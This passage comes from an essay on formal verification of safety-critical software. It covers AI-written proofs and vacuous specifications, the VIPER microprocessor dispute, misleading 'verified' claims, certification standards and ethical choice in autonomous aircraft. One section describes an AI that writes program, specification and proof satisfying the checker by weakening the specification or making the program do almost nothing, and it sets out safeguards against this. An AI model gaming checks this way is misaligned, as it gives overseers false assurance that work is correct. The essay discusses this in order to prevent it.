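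*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's November 2026 work on the messaging app Signal, in which an AI agent wrote the specification under human guidance and a team of other agents wrote the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved specification. The theorems concern the machine code for a type of processor common in phones. They include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still cannot read earlier messages.

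The technical report gives about 6.5 million lines of proofs, while the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri gives "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. If a careful reviewer reads 100 lines an hour, the trusted lines would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, and the proofs would take more than 30 years. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that nobody would read the proofs, but six and a half weeks is reasonable for an app that so many people depend on for their privacy.

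EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the Signal result covers only a test program for two-person conversations, not Signal's whole library. Some of the proofs are symbolic, meaning they treat encryption as perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing. Others are computational, meaning they allow the attacker to guess and calculate but assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Neither kind can establish that the encryption will never be broken. The researchers also put bugs from the software's past back into the code to test whether their method would catch them.

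### Verified programs with little to verify

The Anthropic and DeepMind projects had a definite theorem to prove, but a project may not have one when an AI also writes the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier team's method for getting an AI to write verified programs, this time using Claude Opus 4.7. The programs solved simple exercises and were written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The researchers asked for ten solutions to each of 164 problems, or 1,640 programs in all.

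Dafny's verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of them. Of those it accepted, 94.7 per cent had no postcondition, so the verifier had nothing to prove about the program's result. Another 3.4 per cent had a postcondition that did not refer to the separate specification, and only 1.9 per cent had one that did.

The explanation is fairly innocent, since the example the earlier team gave its AI also lacked a postcondition. It listed the expected results for a few inputs, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. The verifier did prove some things, such as that the programs would finish. Most of the programs also appeared to be correct, since 92.6 per cent of all 1,640 passed the standard tests and 77.4 per cent passed a stricter set. But "99.1 per cent verified" would badly mislead most people about what had been proved.

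Vempaty and colleagues warn against reading too much into the 1.9 per cent. A postcondition such as "the result is twice the input" is meaningful even if it mentions no separate specification, and a program can refer to a specification that is true of everything. A missing reference is therefore not the same as a vacuous proof. The 94.7 per cent is more worrying, because a verifier cannot prove a result correct when nobody has stated what the result should be.

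They also tested their own system, which does require every proof to refer to the separate specification. On two sets of problems it produced 1,080 and 1,545 programs with every part verified. Of these, 124 (11.5 per cent) and 229 (14.8 per cent) failed tests that the system had not seen. Weak specifications may have caused some of these failures, but so may errors in the tests or in translating the programs into another language. The researchers did not work out how many failures each caused.

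The researchers give an example of a specification that is too weak. For the task of finding the largest number in a list, it requires only that the result not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it. One can catch this by checking whether the specification accepts a wrong answer. When the researchers ran checks of this kind on 1,316 verified programs from the second set that had also passed the hidden tests, only 535 passed these checks. So even when a program works and has a proof, the specification behind the proof may be poor.

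FaithformBench, a benchmark from August 2026, concerns a related danger, which is that a formal statement may silently differ from the one somebody asked for. Suppose a hospital asks for a proof that the pump's rate never exceeds the patient's limit, and the AI writes:

```
∀ rate. ∃ limit. rate ≤ limit
```

A theorem stating that for every rate there is some limit it does not exceed is true of every pump, because there is always a larger number. A busy reader could easily approve it because it contains all the right words.

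### Five checks, in order

People who receive a proof can catch most of these problems without reading it. The easiest checks come first, and there is little point in starting one until the previous one has succeeded.

1. **Rerun the checker.** Somebody other than the maker should do this on a clean computer, with a second, independently written checker if there is one. They should also confirm that the program in the proof is the one installed in the product.
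2. **List the axioms.** Proof assistants can print every axiom on which a theorem depends, including steps that somebody left unproved. As Vempaty and colleagues mention, Dafny has markers that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, so a reviewer should search for those as well.
3. **Show that the assumptions can hold.** One example in which they are all true is enough. Nobody could have found one for the clock that must show infinitely many whole numbers in a second.
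4. **Try the specification on right and wrong outputs.** It should accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. The person who chooses them should do so before seeing the formal specification, so as not to repeat its mistakes.
5. **Plant faults in the program.** If the proof still succeeds after a dangerous change, the theorem does not protect anyone against that danger.

The pump example shows what the last two checks can find. The improved line was `rate := min(requested, limit)`, with a limit for each patient, and the obvious specification is `rate ≤ limit`. All quantities are nonnegative. Suppose a reviewer tries three faulty versions of the line, then adds two requirements to the specification, one at a time.

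| Program | `rate ≤ limit` | Also `rate ≤ requested` | Also `rate = requested` if the request is within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rate := min(requested, limit)` | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| `rate := max(requested, limit)` | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| `rate := limit` | Proved | Fails | Fails |
| `rate := 0` | Proved | Proved | Fails |

The obvious specification allows a pump that ignores the nurse and always delivers the patient's maximum, so a child whose limit is 2 gets 2 even if the nurse enters 0.8. With the first added requirement, the specification still allows a pump that never delivers anything, which could kill a patient who needs the drug. The second added requirement rules that out. A reviewer can work all this out in a few minutes without understanding the proof.

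Planted faults can mislead in two ways. Some changes are harmless, such as storing the same number under another name, so the proof should still succeed. Others affect something the makers never meant the proof to cover, such as the alarm's volume. A person has to look at each change the proof doesn't catch and decide which kind it is.

The makers are well placed to run the checks, since they have the files and the expertise. The buyer of a dangerous system should also be able to repeat the checks, because a maker who has spent months on a proof isn't the best person to look for reasons to distrust it. Some companies will reasonably refuse to publish their code, but they could still let an independent laboratory run the checks under a confidentiality agreement.

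### When an AI writes everything and a person approves it

Suppose an AI writes the program, specification and proof for a pump, and an engineer approves the result. If the pump then kills a child because the specification was too weak, it may seem that nobody is to blame. The engineer did not write the specification, the managers did not read it, and the child's parents cannot hold the AI to account.

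Letting an AI write a proof that nobody understands is usually reasonable because the checker catches false steps, but no such checker exists for the specification. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) describe this division of labour in their own project in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*. AI agents wrote the proofs by themselves, as part of 237,000 lines of Lean about 16,700 lines of code. The agents also helped turn cryptographic standards into formal specifications, but experts still had to design and review them.

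An AI that controls all three parts can satisfy the checker in ways nobody wants. If a proof fails, the AI can correct the program, weaken the specification, or change the program to do almost nothing, so that it cannot go wrong. Anthropic and Theorem anticipated the problem of programs that do almost nothing. According to Lim and colleagues, their system penalised changes to a library, rewarded the AI for proving which inputs a change affected, and logged every change for audit. A simple precaution against weakening the specification is to settle it before proving starts and require a person's approval for any later change, much as DeepMind did.

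An AI that writes both the program and the specification may also make the same mistake in both. If it misreads a limit in units per hour as units per minute, it may write that error into each of them, and the proof will still succeed. Even separate programmers tend to make errors on the same inputs, so there is little reason to expect one AI's errors in the program and the specification to be independent. The right and wrong outputs in the fourth check should therefore come from somebody who knows the ward.

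Before approving the pump, the engineer has to do more than read the specification carefully, given the tendency to approve that Siu and colleagues found. But the engineer does not have to repeat all the work in person. Like van de Poel and Sand's transport director, the engineer can meet the responsibility by making sure that competent people have run the five checks, reviewing their findings, and refusing to approve the pump if the findings are bad.

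An engineer who approves the pump because the screen shows "verified", and who could have asked for the checks, is at least partly to blame. The engineer has much less control if the company allows one afternoon to review 26,000 lines and replaces anyone who objects. Most of the blame then belongs to the managers, who set up a review that could not find any problems. They may have wanted an engineer there mainly to have somebody to blame, which would make their conduct worse.

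Volunteers wrote many of the fuzz harnesses as tests and may have promised nothing about them. Lim and colleagues stress that a fuzz harness was never meant to be a specification. Whoever turns one into the standard for a library becomes responsible for checking whether it is good enough. If the harness misses the second read from a stream, it would be unfair to blame the volunteer who wrote it.

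The duties are lighter when nobody intends to rely on the theorem. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude write a formal version of some of the company's software. After a couple of short prompts, he had 16 sets of proposed corrections to the code. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but add that it does not yet establish that the code is correct. A programmer who uses an AI this way can judge each correction separately, and the only harm from a weak specification is that it misses some bugs. The pump's makers could do this too, and should fix any bugs they find. But if they also mean to tell a hospital that they have proved the pump safe, somebody must first check what the proof is about.

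## Reporting what was proved and deciding how far to rely on it

Few of the people who depend on a proof see it. Hospital staff read a sentence in a brochure, and a regulator reads a summary and perhaps opens some of the files. Those who report a proof therefore have to make clear what it covers, and their readers have to decide how far to rely on it. Both the reporting and the decisions about reliance went badly with a British microprocessor of the 1980s.

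### The VIPER microprocessor

John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed VIPER, short for "verifiable integrated processor for enhanced reliability", at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence. It was meant for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. They kept it simple, made it stop when it met an error, and set out to prove that its circuits did what its specification required. Because a direct proof was beyond the methods of the time, they described the chip at four levels of increasing detail and planned to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above.

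The sociologist MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, tells the history of the project. Brock and Hunt (1991), in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, went through the proof link by link for NASA. This is how far it got:

| Level | What it describes | Link to a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| A. Top-level specification | What each instruction does | None needed |
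| B. Major-state machine | The phases of carrying out an instruction | Proved against A |
| C. Block model | The main components and what each does | Partial proof against A, never finished |
| D. Gate-level design | The circuits | Simulated against C, not proved |

Cullyer's hand proof linking A and B took three weeks. Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, spent six months redoing it with a theorem prover, in more than a million steps. *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (Cohn, 1987) reports the result. The work exposed errors in level B that Cullyer had missed. For instance, level B had the processor check whether the previous instruction was legal, instead of the one it had just fetched. The chips did not have this fault, because the designers had invented level B only to make the proof easier.

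Cohn then tried to prove level C directly against level A, bypassing level B, so the one finished proof was no longer part of the chain. She stopped in 1988, after more than seven million steps, because finishing would have taken much more work for what she called a "dwindling research interest".

The designers compared simulations of C and D on more than 6,000 test patterns, but nobody proved that these patterns covered every case. The arithmetic unit was too large for this method, so the designers simulated it in four-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole unit.

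Level A also had gaps. It left out what happens when the memory does not respond in time, though stopping in that event was one of VIPER's safety features. It also described addition as an operation on strings of bits, without connecting it to the addition of positive and negative whole numbers, so even if every link had been complete, a programmer could not have used level A to prove that a VIPER program correctly adds 2 and −3.

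Meanwhile, the claims about VIPER grew stronger. Cullyer and Pygott wrote in a 1987 paper that they had used formal methods to prove that the gate-level designs conform to the top-level specification, though according to MacKenzie the paper made clear that part of the proof was still under construction. A 1988 advertisement for VIPER seminars promised "a proof that the chip conforms to" its specification, omitting that qualification and extending the claim from the design to the physical chip. The technical press went further and reported a mathematical proof that VIPER was free of design faults, which would also have required the specification to be right.

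VIPER was already on sale when Cohn (1988) reported on the unfinished link in *Correctness properties of the Viper block model*. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn (1989) contrasted what people can verify with what they sometimes claim to have verified. According to MacKenzie, Cohn argued that a formal proof can connect levels A to D, but no proof can close the gap between the designers' intentions and level A, or the gap between level D and the actual chip. The designers knew this, and had arranged for two companies to make the chips by different processes in case one of them introduced an error.

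Brock and Hunt concluded that VIPER had been verified only in the traditional engineering sense, by extensive simulation and informal checks. Their company was developing its own formally proven processor, so they had a stake in the conclusion. But Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of their draft. In a foreword to the report, Kershaw was still confident that the chips were correct, but accepted that nobody can strictly claim a proof of a physical device.

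The dispute led to a lawsuit by Charter Technologies, a small English firm that had contracted in 1988 to sell the software tools for VIPER. Sales were poor, mainly because VIPER was slow and customers preferred processors whose bugs they already knew. Only one defence project and a system for railway crossings in Australia adopted it. In January 1991 Charter sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The Ministry contested this vigorously, and nobody had found a fault in the design of the chips. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge had to decide what counts as a mathematical proof.

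Digby Dyke, Charter's managing director, produced the 1988 advertisement, so the firm that accused the Ministry of misrepresentation had helped spread the claim. Dyke may well have believed it, since it came from a respected government laboratory. But a firm that cites a proof to sell a processor for nuclear power stations ought to ask the people responsible for the proof whether it is finished.

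After the lawsuit ended, the safety engineer Martyn Thomas defended the claim that VIPER had been proved correct. He argued that if only a fully formal derivation counts as proof, most of mathematics is unproven, and that engineers should accept the informal methods that satisfy mathematicians. This is a fair point about the word "proof", but it does little to support the claim about VIPER. An informal proof still has to cover every case, and nobody had shown, formally or informally, that the 6,000 patterns did.

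### What the word "verified" leaves out

In his unfinished textbook *Theorem Proving and Algebra*, Goguen (2006) wrote that one could well argue that knowingly making false or misleading claims about the reliability of a critical system should be a crime. He had no doubt that it is "a grave moral offense". He held that the most anyone can truthfully say about a "verified chip" is that certain kinds of design error are now far less likely. Someone still has to manufacture and install the chip correctly and supply it with the right power and data, and its users must not override its warnings.

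Goguen's judgement applies to people who know they are misleading others. The VIPER story has no clear example of this, and such cases are probably not the norm. A salesperson who writes "proved safe" in a brochure after a short talk with an engineer may believe it. Like John, who threw away the instructions for the treadmill, the salesperson is culpable if finding out the truth would have been easy. The engineer who sees the brochure and does not object has a weaker excuse, having known what the proof covers.

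A claim can also mislead when the proof is complete and correct. Suppose the makers of the infusion pump with the fixed limit of 10 units an hour advertise it as "formally verified". They proved that the rate never exceeds 10, but the phrase "formally verified" doesn't identify that property, and readers will probably take it to mean "safe". A hospital pharmacist who would have asked what happens with children may assume that the mathematicians have dealt with that. The advertisement also makes the limit of 10 look like a result of the proof, when it was a decision people made and a children's doctor could have challenged.

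If a child then dies, everyone at the hospital believes the software was right, and suspicion falls on the nurse. The makers are still just as responsible for the number, but the people who could have held them to account don't know there was a number to ask about. MacKenzie treated this kind of misplaced trust as a cause of death in its own right, and his survey of fatal accidents involving computers included cases in which false confidence in the computer seemed to be a dominant reason operators began or continued something they would otherwise have avoided.

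Keles proposes abolishing the phrase "formally verified software" as soon as possible. He wants people to always say which properties of a system they proved, what they did not prove and what they trusted. He grants that the phrase used to do little harm. When researchers announced a verified compiler or kernel, others could assume that the property was worth proving, because the work took years and the researchers' reputations depended on it. Other specialists also reviewed these projects and built on them. Now that AI systems write proofs easily, Keles guesses that there is perhaps a thousand times as much "formally verified" software as before, and nobody can infer from a proof that someone thought hard about what to prove.

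Naming the property won't by itself prevent misunderstanding, since "we verified the dose-limit property of the pump" still leaves out where the limit came from. The developers of the seL4 kernel do better by publishing a list of what their proofs assume, including that the hardware works correctly and that the boot code and some short pieces of assembly code are correct. They also warn in the list that the proofs do not rule out information leaks through the timing of operations. An engineer who wants to use seL4 in a medical device can use the list to decide which items need more evidence.

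### A bad claim and a better one

A bad claim for the improved pump, which has a limit for each patient, would be: "The P4 infusion pump is formally verified and mathematically proven safe." The following invented example is better:

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Property | The program never sets a rate above the limit that staff have entered for the patient. If the requested rate is within the limit, the program sets exactly that rate. |
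| Artefact and version | The compiled dosing program, version 4.2, on the P4 pump's main processor |
| Assumptions | The limit is right for the patient. The motor delivers the rate that the program sets. The processor works as its manual describes. |
| Trusted base | The proof checker; 1,900 lines of definitions and processor model; the motor's control program, which we tested but did not verify |
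| Reviewer | An independent laboratory, which we paid, reran the proof in May and tried the specification on 60 doses that hospital pharmacists had chosen |
| Approval of the specification | Our chief engineer, on the advice of two children's hospitals |

This claim is much less impressive, but people can use it. The pharmacist learns that someone at the hospital has to choose the limits. The hospital's technicians learn that the motor is worth testing and that the claim doesn't cover version 4.3. If the makers can't fill in one of the rows, they find a gap in their account of the proof before a customer does.

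The version matters because, according to Brock and Hunt, different revisions of the same processor had behaved differently despite carrying the same part number. This was one reason for designing VIPER.

A nurse on shift should not have to read the table. Bowen's *The Ethics of Safety-Critical Systems* warns that too much documentation is as bad as too little if it buries the real information, and a company could easily use forty pages of assumptions to protect itself in court while informing nobody. It would be enough to write on the pump, "This pump will not exceed the limit you enter, but it cannot check whether that limit is right." The full claim should be available to anyone who wants it, and whoever has to make an assumption true should be told about it.

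### Opening the proof to others

Readers of the better claim still have to trust the makers or the laboratory. Abramson and Pike argue that makers should publish their proofs. They borrow the argument from the free software movement, whose founder, Richard Stallman, holds that users should be free to study, change and share a program. Outsiders can see how a published proof works, improve it and share the labour, as the volunteers who built most of the Linux operating system did. Pike discovered the contradictory axioms in a published theory only because its author had made the full specification public.

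Abramson and Pike raise a commercial objection to Stallman that applies equally to proofs. Large software projects are expensive and risky, and companies may not undertake them if competitors can copy the results. Society may gain more from the investment than it loses through secrecy. Abramson and Pike accept this as a reason to doubt that all software should be open. They do not claim to have settled the matter for proofs, and suggest only that the need to check proofs may outweigh this objection for certain uses.

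For safety-critical systems, the case for publication probably outweighs commercial secrecy, at least for part of what a company holds. A theorem, its definitions and its assumptions reveal much less than the program does. A pump maker would give competitors very little by publishing the specification of a dose limit. The objection from secrecy is stronger for a proof about the compiled program, because publishing the proof normally means publishing the program too. VIPER's gate-level designs were commercial secrets, so the public could not check the last step of the verification. Brock and Hunt could examine as much as they did because NASA commissioned them and the designers agreed to interviews. A company that wants to keep its program secret can arrange a similar review, provided that the reviewers are free to publish an unfavourable conclusion.

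### What certifiers accept

A passenger cannot examine the proofs about an aircraft's software, so a certifier does it on the passenger's behalf. Aviation regulators in America and Europe accept the standard DO-178C as a way for companies to show that their software is fit to fly. Its 2011 supplement on formal methods, DO-333, lets proofs replace many reviews of requirements and designs, and many of the tests that compare a program with its requirements. Airbus had already replaced some tests of small program units with proofs on the A380, under an earlier edition of the standard.

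The supplement requires the method to be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The company must state and justify its assumptions. If it proves a property of the source code, it must show that the compiled program keeps that property. Ordinary testing also lets engineers measure which parts of the code the tests exercised, and so notice code that no requirement calls for. A proof provides no such measurement, so the company must show in other ways that its requirements are complete and that the program does nothing unintended. It must still test the program on the real hardware, which is wise because such a test can reveal that the model of the hardware was wrong.

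Britain's Ministry of Defence went further for a time. In 1986 a government advisory council had suggested that proof should eventually be compulsory for any system whose failure could kill more than ten people. In April 1991, three months after Charter sued, the Ministry issued an interim version of Defence Standard 00-55, which called for formal proof of the programs most crucial to safety. It distinguished a "Formal Proof", in which every line follows from axioms or earlier lines, from a "Rigorous Argument" of the kind that mathematicians publish. *Proof and the computer* (MacKenzie, 1996) connects formal proof with the authority of logic and rigorous argument with that of mathematics. The Ministry preferred formal proofs, but allowed rigorous arguments for a lower level of assurance because formal proofs take skilled people so much time. It also had a procedure for exceptions.

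The Ministry dropped this requirement in 2004, when it replaced 00-55 with a new edition of another standard, 00-56, which obliges contractors to argue that their system is safe and largely leaves the choice of evidence to them. A contractor cannot easily evade a requirement for proof by pleading cost, but can meet it by proving something unimportant. Requiring a convincing argument instead avoids this problem, but relies much more on the judgement of whoever has to be convinced.

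### From a proof to a probability

Regulators limit how often a system may fail, but proofs and most software standards are not stated in terms of frequency. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, illustrates this with DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. It set 57 objectives for software at Level C, 65 at Level B and 66 at Level A, while regulators allow roughly 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ failures an hour at those levels. Rushby asks why eight more objectives should make software a hundred times as reliable, and how one more could do the same again.

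His answer develops Littlewood's idea of estimating the probability that a program has no faults. Software is "perfect" if it will never fail, however long people use it. This is a stronger condition than correctness, because a correct program can have the wrong specification. Hardly anyone would assert that a real program is perfect, but an assessor may think it possibly perfect and give a probability. Because perfect software never fails, the probability of failure is the probability that the software is imperfect multiplied by the probability that it fails if it is. Take a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. Each occasion on which it has to act is called a demand. With invented figures:

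```
P(fails) = P(imperfect) × P(fails, if imperfect)
         = 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴
         = 10⁻⁷ per demand
```

Testing could not establish 10⁻⁷ directly, since that would take about 30 million demands without a failure, but it can provide good evidence for the 10⁻⁴. The 10⁻³, the probability that the program is imperfect, can't be measured by testing because a given program is either perfect or not. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable teams might have written for the same job, and asking what share of them would be imperfect. But nobody has those programs to count, so the figure reflects how strongly the assessor believes that this program is perfect. If a second, equally competent assessor would say 10⁻², the combined figure becomes 10⁻⁶.

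Multiplying the two figures can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that the developers were careful, in which case both probabilities are practically zero. If they were careless, there is a 10 per cent chance that the program is imperfect, and an imperfect program will fail once in 100 demands. The average figures are still 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴, so their product is 10⁻⁷. But the real chance of failure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times higher, because carelessness raises both probabilities. Rushby warns that an assessor's beliefs about the two quantities are unlikely to be independent, and recommends cautious assumptions to deal with this. The most cautious is that imperfect software always fails, which makes the probability of failure equal to the probability of imperfection, here 10⁻³.

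Rushby suggests that an assessor who has read a proof could estimate the probability of imperfection by adding the probabilities of three problems. The worst, in his experience, is that the formal statements do not mean what people think they mean. The second is that something was missed between the different tools and models. The third, a faulty theorem prover, is much less of a worry, because although all the major provers have had flaws, he knew of no false result that anyone had gone on to use. He thinks an assessor could justify about 10⁻⁴ for each of the first two and 10⁻⁵ for the third, for a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

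He leaves out the risk that the requirements are wrong, although he believes that wrong requirements cause most failures of safety-critical systems. He reasons that such an error undermines the argument for the whole system, so the assessor should deal with it there. This division of labour is reasonable, but someone still has to include that risk in the overall estimate. If there is a one in fifty chance that a pump's dose limit is wrong for some of its patients, the probability of imperfection is about 2 per cent, and the 2 × 10⁻⁴ from other sources hardly affects the total.

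The idea is most useful for a system with two parts, a complex one that does the work and a simple one that watches for danger and steps in. Engineers can bound the chance that both fail by multiplying the main program's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. They cannot multiply the failure rates of the two programs, because both may fail on the same difficult inputs. A perfect monitor will work even on the inputs that defeat the main program, and the assessor can assume that an imperfect one fails whenever the main program does. With 10⁻⁴ for each figure, the chance that both fail is at most 10⁻⁸ per demand. Makers therefore have a good reason to concentrate their proof effort on a small monitor. They also have to consider the harm if the monitor steps in needlessly. Rushby expects this to be less serious as a rule, but stopping a pump can kill a patient who depends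 on the drug.

### The safety case

A safety case brings such judgements together. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The makers start with a claim, divide it into smaller claims, and supply evidence for each. For the pump, the main claim might be that it will not overdose patients on an adult ward, and part of the argument might be:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Who can judge it |
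|---|---|---|
| The program never exceeds the limit that staff enter | Proof | Verification specialists |
| The motor delivers the rate that the program sets | Tests on 200 pumps | Mechanical engineers |
| Staff enter the limit that the pharmacist prescribed | Trials on three wards | Nurses |
| The prescribed limits are safe for the patients | Clinical studies | Doctors |

The main claim fails if any of the four is false. The table makes it hard to present the proof as evidence that the pump is safe, because the proof supports only one row. Rushby would add thorough testing even to that row, because it provides independent evidence and also checks the assumptions behind the proof. He holds that any failure in the final tests casts doubt on the whole argument, so the makers should not just fix the bug and carry on.

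A safety case can turn into paperwork that defends a conclusion everyone has already reached. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers and was full of errors. The people who prepared it had largely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for so long. A proof could encourage the same attitude, since an assessor who sees a theorem in the first row of the table may hurry through the nurses' row. Assessors should therefore spend the most time on the weakest row, and should be able to reject the case without losing the next contract.

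A hospital that buys the pump can't repeat all this work and usually doesn't have to. It can reasonably rely on a competent, independent assessor. But it must check which uses the safety case covers, because only the hospital knows which wards will use the pumps. If the case covers only adults and the hospital sends the pump to the children's ward, it has no assessment to rely on for that use.

### After a change

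A proof about a program applies only to the version that was verified. Changing a single bit can reverse what a program does, so in principle any change could make any theorem about it false. In practice, good design limits how much has to be proved again. If each part of a program has its own specification, and the proofs about the other parts rely only on that specification, developers can rewrite one part and prove that it still meets its specification without redoing the other proofs.

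| What changes | What the makers must do again |
|---|---|
| One part of the program, but not its specification | Prove that part |
| The specification of one part | Prove that part and everything that relies on it |
| The compiler or processor | Prove the compiled program again, or find new evidence that the compiler and processor can be trusted |
| The specification of the whole system | Decide whether it is what people need, then prove it |
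| The patients, staff or surroundings | Judge the assumptions again, though the proof itself still holds |

VIPER is an example of a partial repeat. In August 1989 its designers used a better method to check the lower levels of a new version, which could work in pairs that compared each other's results. The comparing circuits had too many inputs for the new tool, but the designers confirmed that everything else was correct, according to Kershaw's foreword to Brock and Hunt. Kershaw was right to mention the exception, because those circuits were the new part.

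The last row of the table is the easiest to overlook, because the program stays the same. *The Ethics of Safety-Critical Systems* uses the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of careless reuse. The rocket's first flight, in 1996, carried guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than Ariane 4, so one number became too large for the space the program had for it, and the rocket was destroyed less than a minute after launch. A proof that the number would always fit, based on Ariane 4's flight path, would still have been valid after the failure, because it would not have covered Ariane 5's flight path.

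Redoing a proof can delay an urgent correction. Suppose the pump's makers discover that its alarm sometimes stays silent, and they can correct this in a day but need a month to redo the proof. They should not wait for the proof if the silent alarm is more dangerous than the unproved change, and it probably is if the change does not touch the code that sets the dose. They can test the new version, release it, and tell hospitals that the proof applies only to the old one. They should also remove the claim from the brochure until they finish the new proof.

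## Verifying vehicles and robots that make their own decisions

An infusion pump gives the dose a nurse requests, so a proof about the pump can leave the choice of dose to the nurse. But an uncrewed aircraft that runs low on fuel may have to choose where to land by itself. Its makers therefore need to specify which choice is right.

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues observe that regulators assume a civilian pilot does not mean to commit murder, and will break the Rules of the Air (aviation's highway code) if that is the only way to save a life. Engineers cannot assume the same of a program, so they have to write a requirement such as "the aircraft never chooses to do something dangerous unless it has no other option" and show that the program meets it.

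It is not obvious who should write such requirements. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) considers regulators, designers and users, and suggests that all three may have a part. It also mentions that Germany's transport ministry planned a policy under which a car should damage property rather than injure people, and should never classify people by age or size.

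### Separating the decision from the sensors

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) sets out a method for verifying such choices that depends on dividing the aircraft's software into parts. Perception software turns numbers from the sensors into short statements such as "fuel is low". A decision-making program, called a rational agent, stores these statements as its "beliefs" and uses them to select a plan. A control system then carries out the plan by moving the rudder and adjusting the engine.

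The researchers verify only the agent, because its few yes-or-no beliefs can combine in only a few ways, while sensor readings can vary endlessly. Dennis (2023), in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, gives the example of a robot with two possible beliefs, that there is an obstacle and that there is a path. A model checker can try all four combinations and confirm that the robot tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The robot may still not stop, for instance because its brakes have failed. Fisher (2015) therefore described the method as verifying what a system tries to do and why, rather than what it does.

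For the aircraft, the method has five steps:

1. The makers list ethical concerns, such as "do not collide with people", and rank them by how bad it would be to violate each one.
2. In normal flight, the agent uses plans that already obey the Rules of the Air. If it has no suitable plan, or has tried one without success, it asks a separate route planner for more.
3. The planner labels each new plan with the concerns that the plan might violate.
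4. The agent compares the plans, starting with the most serious concerns. At the first rank where two plans differ, the one with fewer violations is better.
5. A model checker explores the situations the agent could face, and confirms that it always selects the least bad plan.

### An emergency landing

In the researchers' low-fuel case, the aircraft cannot find a safe landing site, and the planner offers three plans. A higher number means a more serious concern.

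| Plan | Concerns it may violate |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

Landing in the field with people is the worst plan because it alone has a violation of rank 5. The other two plans each have one violation of rank 4, so the agent compares them at rank 3. Only landing in the field with power lines has a violation at that rank, so the agent lands on the road.

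A later version of the case adds an empty field, where landing violates nothing. Each of the four plans may or may not be available, which makes 16 combinations. A model checker went through them and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on a road only if it has no empty field to land in. In a related case, another aircraft keeps flying towards the uncrewed one. The checker confirmed that whenever the selected plan violated a concern, every other untried plan violated one at least as serious. Each property took less than half a minute to check.

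The method checks only whether a plan may violate a concern, not how likely or severe the violation would be. A field with one walker in a far corner therefore counts the same as a field with a thousand people at a concert. The agent would bring down a hospital's power line if that were the only way to avoid even a very small risk to the walker. Some people would accept that, and others would say it endangers more lives than it protects. The proof cannot settle this disagreement because it assumes the ranking.

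It also cannot detect a ranking that somebody has entered incorrectly. In another of the researchers' cases, an uncrewed aircraft's brakes fail on the ground. It can turn left into some runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards an aircraft with people on board. The text ranks damage to the uncrewed aircraft at 1 and a collision with the crewed one at 4, and the agent turns left. But the program listing in the same paper has these two numbers the other way round. This is presumably a slip in the printed version, since the agent made the sensible choice. An agent that used the printed numbers and treated higher ones as worse would drive straight into the crewed aircraft, even though it would still always select the least bad plan according to its ranking.

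### False beliefs

Dennis and colleagues claim to have proved only that the agent selects the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". Suppose the aircraft's camera fails to detect a man lying in long grass. The planner labels the field as empty, the agent lands the aircraft there, and the man dies. The theorem is still true, because landing in the field was the least bad plan given the agent's beliefs.

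In Jackson's scheme, the assumption that the agent's beliefs match the world is part of W, the assumptions about the world. This must hold for predictions as well as observations. For example, if the planner's predictions omit the damage that landing on a road could do to infrastructure, the agent will compare the wrong lists of violations.

The dead man's family would get a poor answer if the makers replied that the aircraft made the best choice it could. The agent did, but it has no say in how good its camera is. The makers chose the camera, decided how much to test it, and decided that a field should count as empty when the camera detects nobody. If they tested it only on people standing up, they are at least partly to blame. (The trained neural networks now common in perception software make such testing harder.)

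### Why approval of the rules is not enough

One way to address the problem of wrong rankings is to show the rules to the people concerned and get their approval. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) use a smart home they had helped to program to argue that there is still something left to verify, even if the program follows the approved rules exactly.

The house controls the lights and can tell people to evacuate. It follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. Under this principle, an action must do more good than harm overall, some good consequence must be intended, no bad one may be, and no bad consequence may be the means to a good one. The programmers gave people's safety a value of +10. They gave having the lights on a value of −1, because it uses electricity. Then they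 considered a fire at night:

```
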